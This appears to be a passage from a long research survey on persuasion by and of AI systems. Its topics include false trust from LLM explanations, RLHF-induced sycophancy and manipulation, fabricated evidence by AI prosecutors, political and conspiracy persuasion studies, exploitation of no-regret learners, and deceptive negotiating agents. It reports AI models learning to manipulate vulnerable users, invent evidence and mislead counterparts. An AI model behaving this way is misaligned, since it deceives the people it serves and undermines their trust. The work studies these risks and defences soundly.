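Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied what readers make of this reasoning. They gave high-school graduates problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned more for judging correctly whether each answer was right. There were 25 people in each group:

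| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful for seeing how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | Not applicable |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| A case for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| A case for and against, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

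A different system, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the texts in the last two rows after R1 had already answered. People still found the one-sided case the most helpful for understanding how R1 reached its answer, and R1's own reasoning the least helpful. They had no way to check whether an explanation described what R1 did, so they seem to have rated how clear it was.

Palod and colleagues conclude that the reasoning persuades people without informing them. Their figures support this for the one-sided case, which made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. But R1's full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it helped people tell them apart. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of a few percentage points could easily be chance.

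### Misleading people without intending to

Pat's broker knows what he wants Pat to believe, but an AI system can learn to mislead without any such plan if its training rewards answers that people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second program learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the AI system is trained to give answers that the program predicts people will prefer.

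Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a system agree more often with users' false beliefs. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of each answer changes as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

The score is the second program's rating, and β measures how strongly training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a system agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. If agreement scores higher, so that its multiplier is twice that of correction, the system will agree 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 33%, of the time after training. With β doubled, the multiplier for agreement is four times that of correction, and the system agrees half the time. If the system had never agreed before training, its rate of agreement would stay at zero.

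Experiments with simulated users have found more serious effects. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating everyone else properly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, a model's claims depended less on what its internal probabilities indicated was true.

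The best-known test with real people is more contested. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. People had three minutes to check each answer. Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but in one version of the experiment, people accepted 65% of its wrong answers after training, up from 41% before. In a similar experiment with computer programs, the share of wrong answers accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

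In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the training cut the stories short. In almost nine cases out of ten, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The program that scored the answers was not given the story at all. Llama 2 therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll supplied the missing text and switched to the newer Llama 3.1, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

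The critics repeated only one of the three experiments, and without human judges. They also doubt that cut-off text explains most of the effect for computer programs, where the problem was less severe. In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen's team argue that cutting text short is common in training, and that real judges often have no time to check long documents. The story experiments therefore show what can happen when neither the AI system nor its judge has the facts, but not that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The critics do accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in practice.

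In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used records of real trials at London's Old Bailey to study AI prosecutors. They trained two small Qwen3 language models to persuade a juror, played by another language model, to convict. The only goal was to raise the juror's belief in guilt, and nothing in the training penalised the models for inventing evidence, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor had to report his truthfully. When the juror started at a 10% probability of conviction, training raised the number of invented claims from about one per trial to more than six.

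Wei and colleagues tested whether these inventions were lies by showing the systems their own false claims and asking whether the claims were true. The systems labelled some as false and others as true. As training continued, they became worse at identifying the inventions as false, even though the inventions became more obvious.

A person who believes a false claim is equally misled whether or not the system could recognise it as false, but the difference matters to anyone trying to detect the deception. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a system with a deliberately planted flaw, and it did no better than chance on their own system.

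### Remedies

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most remedies for overreliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves and those that show how certain the system is.

Explanations that give the case for and against an answer belong to the first group. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, they reduced the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 54.2% to 46.9%, and raised the accuracy of people's judgements from 53.8% to 60.4%. R1's full reasoning raised accuracy just as much. The reduction in wrong answers accepted is small enough to need a larger test. People can also remain overconfident when they have help. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who reached a wrong conclusion with AI assistance rated their confidence above 0.6 out of 1 on average.

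Steyvers and colleagues tested the second approach by matching an explanation's wording to the system's internal probability, so that "I am not sure" appeared when that probability was low. This made people's confidence more accurate and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. They simulated the approach by keeping only responses whose wording happened to match the probability, so they have not shown how people would react to a system that always worked this way.

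*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that citing sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, but warns that broken links or poor sources would presumably not help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a 400-person trial comparing a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. According to Palod and colleagues, these measures reduced overreliance without making people better at deciding when to rely on the AI. Marusich and colleagues describe the disclaimer more favourably.

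Developers can also change how they train AI systems. Wei and colleagues got the best results by combining instructions on legitimate persuasion, examples of honest arguments and penalties for misleading ones. With all three, their small systems balanced persuasiveness and honesty about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Teaching the systems to spot invented evidence did not reliably help by itself. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the score of answers that agree with the user by just enough to stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs.

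To make stated reasoning more faithful, *Position* (2026) suggests changing the factor a system gives as decisive and checking whether its answer changes as the reasoning implies. Training could then reward systems that pass. If the printer buyer's system gave running costs as the reason for its choice, developers could raise the ink price in the question and see whether it recommended another printer. Such training would make the system's explanations of its choices more reliable, but it would not correct a wrong ink price.

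## How does conversational AI change political beliefs, and how accurate is what it says?

In a conversation, an AI system can draw out a person's objections and respond to them, which it can't do when the person only reads its explanation of a single answer. Two studies published in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*, measured how far such conversations shift political views.

In the *Science* study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for one of 707 political positions, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, a conversation raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A 200-word message from GPT-4o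 raised agreement by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it raised agreement by 2.9 points more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

Hause Lin and colleagues recruited voters before real elections for the *Nature* study. American participants exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI system that argued politely for one candidate (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Participants knew that the system would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

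Among 2,306 Americans, an AI system moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris and likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Donald Trump. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the shift towards Harris was about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the AI system moved opponents of a candidate by about 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained after a month.

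The American shifts may have been smaller because voters already knew a lot about Trump and Harris. In an experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was again 10 points or more. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory would also predict large shifts on an unfamiliar question, where few people have a good explanation of their own.

### What makes an AI system more persuasive

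The *Science* study compared several ways to make conversational AI more persuasive. Some involve post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | +1.6 | Higher, for models with the same post-training |
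| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Sending the reply that a second program rates most persuasive (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16, for the most persuasive models |
| Information about the listener | +0.4 | Not reported |

The changes that increased persuasion most also tended to increase the number of checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between versions of the experiment.

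In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by comparing AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while an AI system produced 294 words almost at once.

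The researchers then coached the debaters and limited an AI system to responses of human speed and length. The limit cut the system's checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

But telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the instruction from the *Science* study to four models that talked to Americans about immigration and the minimum wage. The instruction made no clear difference overall, and it reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17 percentage points to 13.

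### Why tailoring adds so little

Knowing the listener gave AI systems only a small advantage in the *Science* study, although Pat and Oscar's broker needed to tell each of them a different story in private. The researchers gave some models the listener's initial rating and reasons for it, and trained others on conversations labelled with details such as age and party. Across all methods, tailoring added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point.

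*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* points out that tailoring depends on people responding differently to the same message.

These results don't refute the theory, because it allows one story to persuade two people who share a prior or a default model. Age and party may also be weak predictors of how someone interprets the facts. And an AI system that replies to objections is tailoring its case, even if it starts with no information about the listener. A better test would measure how each person interprets a set of facts, then give some people a story designed for someone else.

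### Persuasion and accuracy

In the *Science* study, an AI fact-checking system, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as more accurate than not. But with the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, training and tailoring, 30% of claims were rated inaccurate. The researchers estimate that this combination would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had initially disagreed.

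In the *Nature* study, AI systems that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though they were instructed to rely on facts.

The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, suspects that a model pushed to supply more facts eventually runs out of true ones. In the *Science* study, false claims did not add to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Telling a Llama model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

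False claims may persuade as well as true ones, even if they don't persuade better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans*, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI system durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Later work found that belief also fell when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect doesn't depend on trust in AI.

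The same technique can spread conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for it or against it. Fact-checking rated 91% of the theories as false. The table shows the change in belief on a 100-point scale and the share of GPT-4o's checkable claims that were clearly false:

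| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguing for | Belief after arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When GPT-4o was not instructed to be accurate, it was not consistently more persuasive arguing against a false theory than arguing for it. Very large changes in belief were more common when it argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its original level. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

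Telling the AI to be accurate reduced the harmful effect by about two thirds and left the helpful one nearly intact. The number of checkable claims hardly changed, at about 12 per conversation, so it can't fully explain the persuasion. False claims probably matter more here than in ordinary politics, because there is little true evidence for a false conspiracy theory, while either side of a tax debate can find plenty.

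AI systems can also reduce belief in new conspiracy theories before investigators have established much. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues recruited people who believed conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to kill Trump or the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, within days of each event. Conversations with the AI reduced belief by about 7 points in both cases, compared with a chat about something else.

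The lasting effects were mixed. After another attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had discussed the first one with the AI system had about half the odds of thinking the truth would stay hidden. A month after the Kirk conversations, 872 participants answered questions about a shooting at a Michigan church. The earlier conversation had no measurable effect on beliefs about the shooting but reduced general belief in conspiracies by 3.3 points.

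### New facts or a new way to read them

An AI system can persuade by supplying new facts, selecting facts that favour one side, or offering a new model of facts the listener already knows. None of these experiments fully separates the three.

Lin and colleagues found that models became much less persuasive when they couldn't use facts. This shows that facts matter, but it doesn't show whether they persuade because they are new to people or because the model uses them to build an interpretation. The conspiracy experiment shows that choosing which facts to present can mislead people, since GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points when about 94% of its checkable claims were not clearly false, though the remaining false claims may have contributed.

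The experiments on Trump and Kirk come closest to isolating interpretation, because one group read a list of the known facts instead of having a conversation. The conversation reduced belief by 5.6 points more than the list did in the Trump experiment and by 6.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. Almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, so the AI system relied less on evidence than it does with older theories and more on urging caution. For example, it told people that a lack of full transparency is different from a deliberate cover-up. This is a claim about likelihoods, because it implies that officials would have few answers in the first week whether or not there was a plot.

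But people could also ask questions in the conversations, and the AI system could mention facts that weren't on the list. The researchers' classification of the system's tactics doesn't settle the matter, because it puts citing a fact in the same category as arguing that an innocent explanation is more plausible.

A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same file of verified facts before they talked with an AI system for the same length of time. The system would give some people a balanced set of new facts and others true facts that all favour one side. With the rest, it would add no facts and only argue about what the file means. Researchers could also ask participants how likely each fact would be if the theory were true and if it were false, to see whether their models had changed.

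### Is this kind of persuasion welcome?

Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, considers the December 2025 studies good news for human rationality. The models were most persuasive when they used evidence and argument, and less persuasive when they used psychological techniques such as appealing to the listener's moral values. Stafford expects people to stop trusting AI systems that prove unreliable, and compares the fear of persuasive AI to a fear that books full of lies could make anyone believe anything.

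That protection works only if people notice the lies. In the first conspiracy experiment, people's trust in AI rose more after GPT-4o argued for a theory than after it argued against one, and they rated its arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a reputation for bias can make an AI system less convincing. But a listener who can't identify false claims has little basis for judging how accurate the system is.

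The more worrying interpretation therefore has better support when someone rewards an AI system only for persuading. The result for accurate arguments suggests a remedy, but that remedy depends on whoever writes the system's instructions. Rand points out that even an AI system that makes only true claims can mislead by omission.

### Petitions, donations and votes

The case for rational persuasion is also weaker for actions than for opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI systems ask British adults to sign real petitions. Conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In the second, telling the AI to give information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. The AI systems mostly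 changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but got signatures mostly from those who already did.

Much of the effect on opinions also disappears with time. *AI out-persuades expert humans* followed up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A conversation in spring might therefore do little for a candidate in November unless the campaign repeated it.

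Campaigns would have to get people to talk to an AI system, and these experiments paid them to do it. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate of $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded by AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods, though the traditional methods were easier to use on a large scale.

The *Nature* study measured voters' attitudes and intentions, not how they voted. Ash, Galletta and Opocher followed Californians through the November 2024 referendums after giving some of them BallotBot, an AI system with access to the official voter guide. BallotBot users answered detailed questions better than users of an ordinary digital guide and were less overconfident. BallotBot had no clear effect on whether people said they had voted or on which way they voted, but it was meant to answer questions, not to persuade.

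## How can an opponent exploit an AI agent that learns with a wrong model?

AI systems can also be the targets of persuasion, because people have begun to let them buy and sell. In December 2025, about seventy people at the AI company Anthropic told AI agents what they wanted to trade and let the agents bargain for them. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. Simpler programs already bid for advertisements and set prices in online marketplaces. These programs learn from past results, so an opponent who knows how they learn can plan its actions to exploit them.

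### A learner that trusts the average

Suppose a program sees after each round what every action would have earned, and always picks the action with the highest average earnings so far. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that this is the best method if each round's results are drawn at random from the same fixed probabilities. The program's model is misspecified against an opponent who plans ahead, because it assumes its opponent never changes habits.

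Take a game with these payoffs:

| | Learner plays L | Learner plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays U | Opponent 0, learner 1 | Opponent 0, learner 0 |
| Opponent plays D | Opponent 2, learner 0 | Opponent 0, learner 1 |

If the learner and the opponent play only once, the opponent gets nothing in any equilibrium. This is because the opponent's best move is D whenever the learner might play L, and the learner's best reply to D is R.

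Suppose they play 100 rounds, and the learner plays L in the first round, when neither action has a record. The opponent plays U for the first 50 rounds, so L builds up a record of 50 points and R has none. The opponent then switches to D. R gains a point in each remaining round, but it only ties L after the last one, so the learner plays L throughout. The opponent earns 2 points in each of the last 50 rounds, an average of 1 per round over the whole game.

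By round 75, the opponent has played D 25 times in a row, but the learner still estimates a two-thirds chance of U from its data. The learner ends with 50 points and could have earned 100 by switching when the opponent did.

Even so, the learner has no regret in the technical sense. Regret is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. Playing R every time would also have earned 50 points.

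### Beating the payoff from commitment

The opponent could have earned almost as much in this game without misleading the learner. If it announced that it would play U 51% of the time, the learner's best reply would be L, and the opponent would average 0.98. The most an opponent can get by committing to a mixture of moves is called the Stackelberg value, which here is 1.

A learner is no-regret if its average regret shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the opponent does. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that under mild assumptions an opponent can always get about the Stackelberg value against such a learner. If the learner has only two actions, or if one side's gain is always the other's loss, the opponent can't get more.

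With three actions it sometimes can. This is a version of their example, with the opponent's payoff first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner plays Middle. The Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

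The opponent can instead play Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. After the first half, the learner's records are 50 points for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Left loses its lead after about 50 rounds of Bottom, and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the best action, but the learner avoids it until the end because of its poor record. The opponent earns 2 points in each of about 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over all 1,000 rounds.

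Practical learning programs are less rigid than this one. Hartline explains that an opponent can predict any program that never randomises and make it earn nothing in every round. A common alternative, exponential weights, picks actions at random but favours those with better records. With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, its regret averages at most 0.017 per round. But it rarely picks an action whose record is far behind. Deng and colleagues prove that the manipulation works against every learner with this property, which they call "mean-based".

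### Free first, expensive later

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) had already identified a similar weakness in bidding programs. Suppose a buyer values an advertising slot at $25 half the time, $50 a quarter of the time and $100 a quarter of the time, and the buyer's program keeps a separate record for each value. A seller who charges the same price every round can earn at most $25 per round on average.

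The seller does better by giving the slot to anyone who bids $100, but charging nothing in the first half of the rounds and $100 in the second half. When the slot is worth $50, the program gains $50 a round at first and then loses $50 a round, so bidding doesn't look like a mistake until the end. When the slot is worth $25, the program stops bidding two thirds of the way through. The seller earns an average of $33 per round. With a more elaborate menu of bids, the seller can take almost all of the $50 that the slot is worth to the buyer on average.

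Braverman and colleagues argue that the program can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or a temporary anomaly, so only someone who knows the seller's plan would find it obvious that the program should stop overpaying.

A program that never bids more than the slot is worth would limit the seller to at most about $29 per round in this example. Braverman and colleagues also design a program that compares its results with those it would have gotten by bidding as if the slot were worth less to it. Against that program, the seller can do no better than charge the same price in every round.

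### Learners that resist manipulation

In the three-action game, the learner would have scored 450 more points if it had played Middle each time it played Right. A gain of this kind is called swap regret. Ordinary regret does not capture it because it measures only what the learner would have gained by playing the same action every time.

A learner that guards against swap regret keeps a separate record for each action, covering only the rounds in which it chose that action. Soon after it switches to Right, its record for Right shows that Middle would have been better in those rounds. It then switches to Middle, and the opponent starts losing 2 points a round.

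Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner whose average swap regret vanishes. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that for any other learner there is a game in which an opponent can do so.

The protection can be slow to arrive. Hartline describes a game in which the opponent earns 1 point whenever the learner makes a mistake that only slightly lowers the learner's own score. If the learner loses 0.01 points per mistake, a learner whose swap regret is down to 0.005 per round may still make the mistake in half the rounds. That gives the opponent 0.5 points per round, although the Stackelberg value is zero.

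A persuader can exploit a program that learns from past cases by first giving it honest evidence. Suppose Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor faces a program that learns whether to convict when an investigation points to guilt. Of 700 defendants, 210 are guilty. The prosecutor investigates the first 400 honestly, which produces 120 convictions, all correct. He then arranges for every investigation to point to guilt. The program convicts the remaining 300 defendants, 210 of them wrongly, because its correct convictions outnumber its wrong ones until the last case. In total, it convicts 60% of defendants, the same share as the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, who knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

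Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, prove that in some persuasion problems the sender can do significantly better than this benchmark against a mean-based receiver. The sender can't do this against a receiver with vanishing swap regret, even if the sender knows facts that the receiver doesn't. But this protection can fail when the receiver has private information, such as how much an advertising slot is worth to it.

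### Budgets and hard planning problems

Bidding programs usually have a budget, which makes them harder to protect. A learner cannot predict whether better opportunities will come later, so it may spend too early or save too long. Therefore, no learner with a budget can guarantee low regret against every opponent.

Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, nevertheless construct a learner that resists manipulation in every such game. It forecasts the opponent's play, chooses the best response its budget allows, and corrects its forecasts separately for each response it makes. Over T rounds, the opponent's total gain above a budgeted version of the Stackelberg value grows only in proportion to √T, so the average gain per round approaches zero as T increases. In exchange, the learner has a weaker guarantee on its own results, which covers only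 opponents whose behavior stays fixed for long stretches.

They also show that an opponent can exploit a learner that adapts quickly. One standard method has low regret over every stretch of a game, but in a game where each player has three actions, an opponent can earn 1/2 per round against it, more than the Stackelberg value of 1/3.

Finding the best manipulation can be difficult too. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that unless P = NP, no efficient method can come close to the best plan in every game, even for an opponent who knows exactly how a mean-based learner works. This does little to protect the advertising buyer, since the seller's two-step plan could be far from the best one and still be profitable.

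When one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent can easily compute a good plan but has less to gain from it. According to *No Coin Left Behind* (2026), the opponent can push a standard learner's regret about as high as the learner's guarantee allows. In a long game, the regret per round still becomes negligible if the learner adjusts at a suitable speed.

### Agents that listen

An opponent can also give a false account directly to an agent built on a language model, because the agent reads the opponent's messages. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used language models as both sender and receiver. The sender tried to move the receiver, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B, towards a claim taken from collections of human debates. Stronger senders such as DeepSeek-R1 moved it substantially further than weaker ones. Training with rewards for successful persuasion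 made a much smaller sender about as persuasive as large ones, and its skill carried over to other receivers.

An agent that is bargaining has a reason to doubt what the other side tells it. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents haggle over ordinary goods such as rice and soap. They tested five language models in 320 negotiations each. In some negotiations, one agent knew both sides' price limits and the other knew only its own. Another language model rated the better-informed agent's honesty and the other agent's credulity from 0 to 4, with 2 as the neutral point.

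Average honesty was between 1.0 and 1.3, meaning the informed agents mostly misled their counterparts or withheld information. Average credulity was between 2.2 and 2.7, so the uninformed agents were slightly too trusting. Yet the uninformed side took between 58% and 70% of the gains from trade. It tended to open with an ambitious price, and the informed side conceded. Believing a false claim therefore did not necessarily cost an agent money.

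When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to sell for profit, its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. With one of the two training methods, the average price rose above the most the untrained buyer was supposed to pay, so the buyer lost money by trading.

Agents can also fail to learn from bad results. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), some simulated consumers kept going to expert sellers even when staying out of the market would have earned them more on average. A mean-based learner would eventually have stopped.

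### How far agents resemble human receivers

In Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, senders did best by saving their lies for the key period, which suggests that many people share the weakness of the learner in the first game. If a person or a program judges an opponent by its overall record, the opponent can exploit either one with the same change of behaviour.

Whether language-model agents have this weakness is less clear. The theorems apply to programs with a known learning rule. The agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* had no memory of earlier negotiations, so no opponent could build up a good record with them.

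These experiments also don't test whether agents choose explanations by how well they fit the data, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume people do. One simple test would be to give agents the company records and advisers' stories that Barron and Fries gave to human investors.

Researchers also can't assume that a language model will respond to persuasion as a person would. Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 conversations. The reviewers generally found the receiver's changes of mind reasonable, but that doesn't show that they would have changed their own minds in the same way. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore (2026) compared simulated receivers with people whose beliefs he tracked through a conversation. Language models given ordinary instructions scored 64 for resemblance to people, a human reference scored 80, and a simulated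 receiver built around Bayes' rule scored 81.

### Protecting agents

The simplest protection is a limit that no message can change. For example, a buyer's software could reject any price above the buyer's maximum. This would have prevented the losses to the trained seller, but a seller could still push the price up to that maximum.

Instructions can also make an agent more careful about whom it believes. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) cites a finding that models accept claims more readily from sources that call themselves experts, even when the claims are wrong. One instruction tested in *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) tells the model to treat insistence, claimed expertise or claimed agreement as a reason to re-check its answer, but not as a reason to change it. This adds little work beyond the extra check. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) examines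 another option, which is to train models on conversations in which they gave up a correct belief. Models trained this way must still be willing to accept valid corrections.

*Under the Influence* (2026) proposes a more elaborate defence for agents that receive advice. The system queries the model separately about what the adviser recommends, how good the result of following the advice would be, and what the model would do without the advice. It then combines the answers using Bayes' rule and updates its estimate of the adviser's intentions after every action. The agent resembles the receiver in Schwartzstein and Sunderam who discounts models that serve the persuader's interest, except that its discount depends on the adviser's behaviour. The defence takes three queries per decision and works only if the model can judge the recommended action well by itself.

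Giving agents more accurate information about each other is not a reliable remedy. Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models in auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 95% of the possible gains from trade when they knew only how everyone's values and costs ranked, but 64% when they knew the exact amounts. With exact information, they demanded better prices, and profitable trades fell through. In another task, where agents exchanged two kinds of goods, exact information raised Claude Sonnet 5's share of the possible gains from 72% to 86% but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 98% to 91%.

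A marketplace can instead make deception expensive. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compared simulated markets that relied on sellers' reputations with markets that also had warrants, which are guarantees backed by money held in escrow. The warrants cut the average number of counterfeit sales from 46 to 14, even though total sales rose from 357 to 462. Buyers' total benefit almost doubled, and sellers' profits rose by about a third. A real marketplace would have to pay someone to hold the money and decide which goods were counterfeit.
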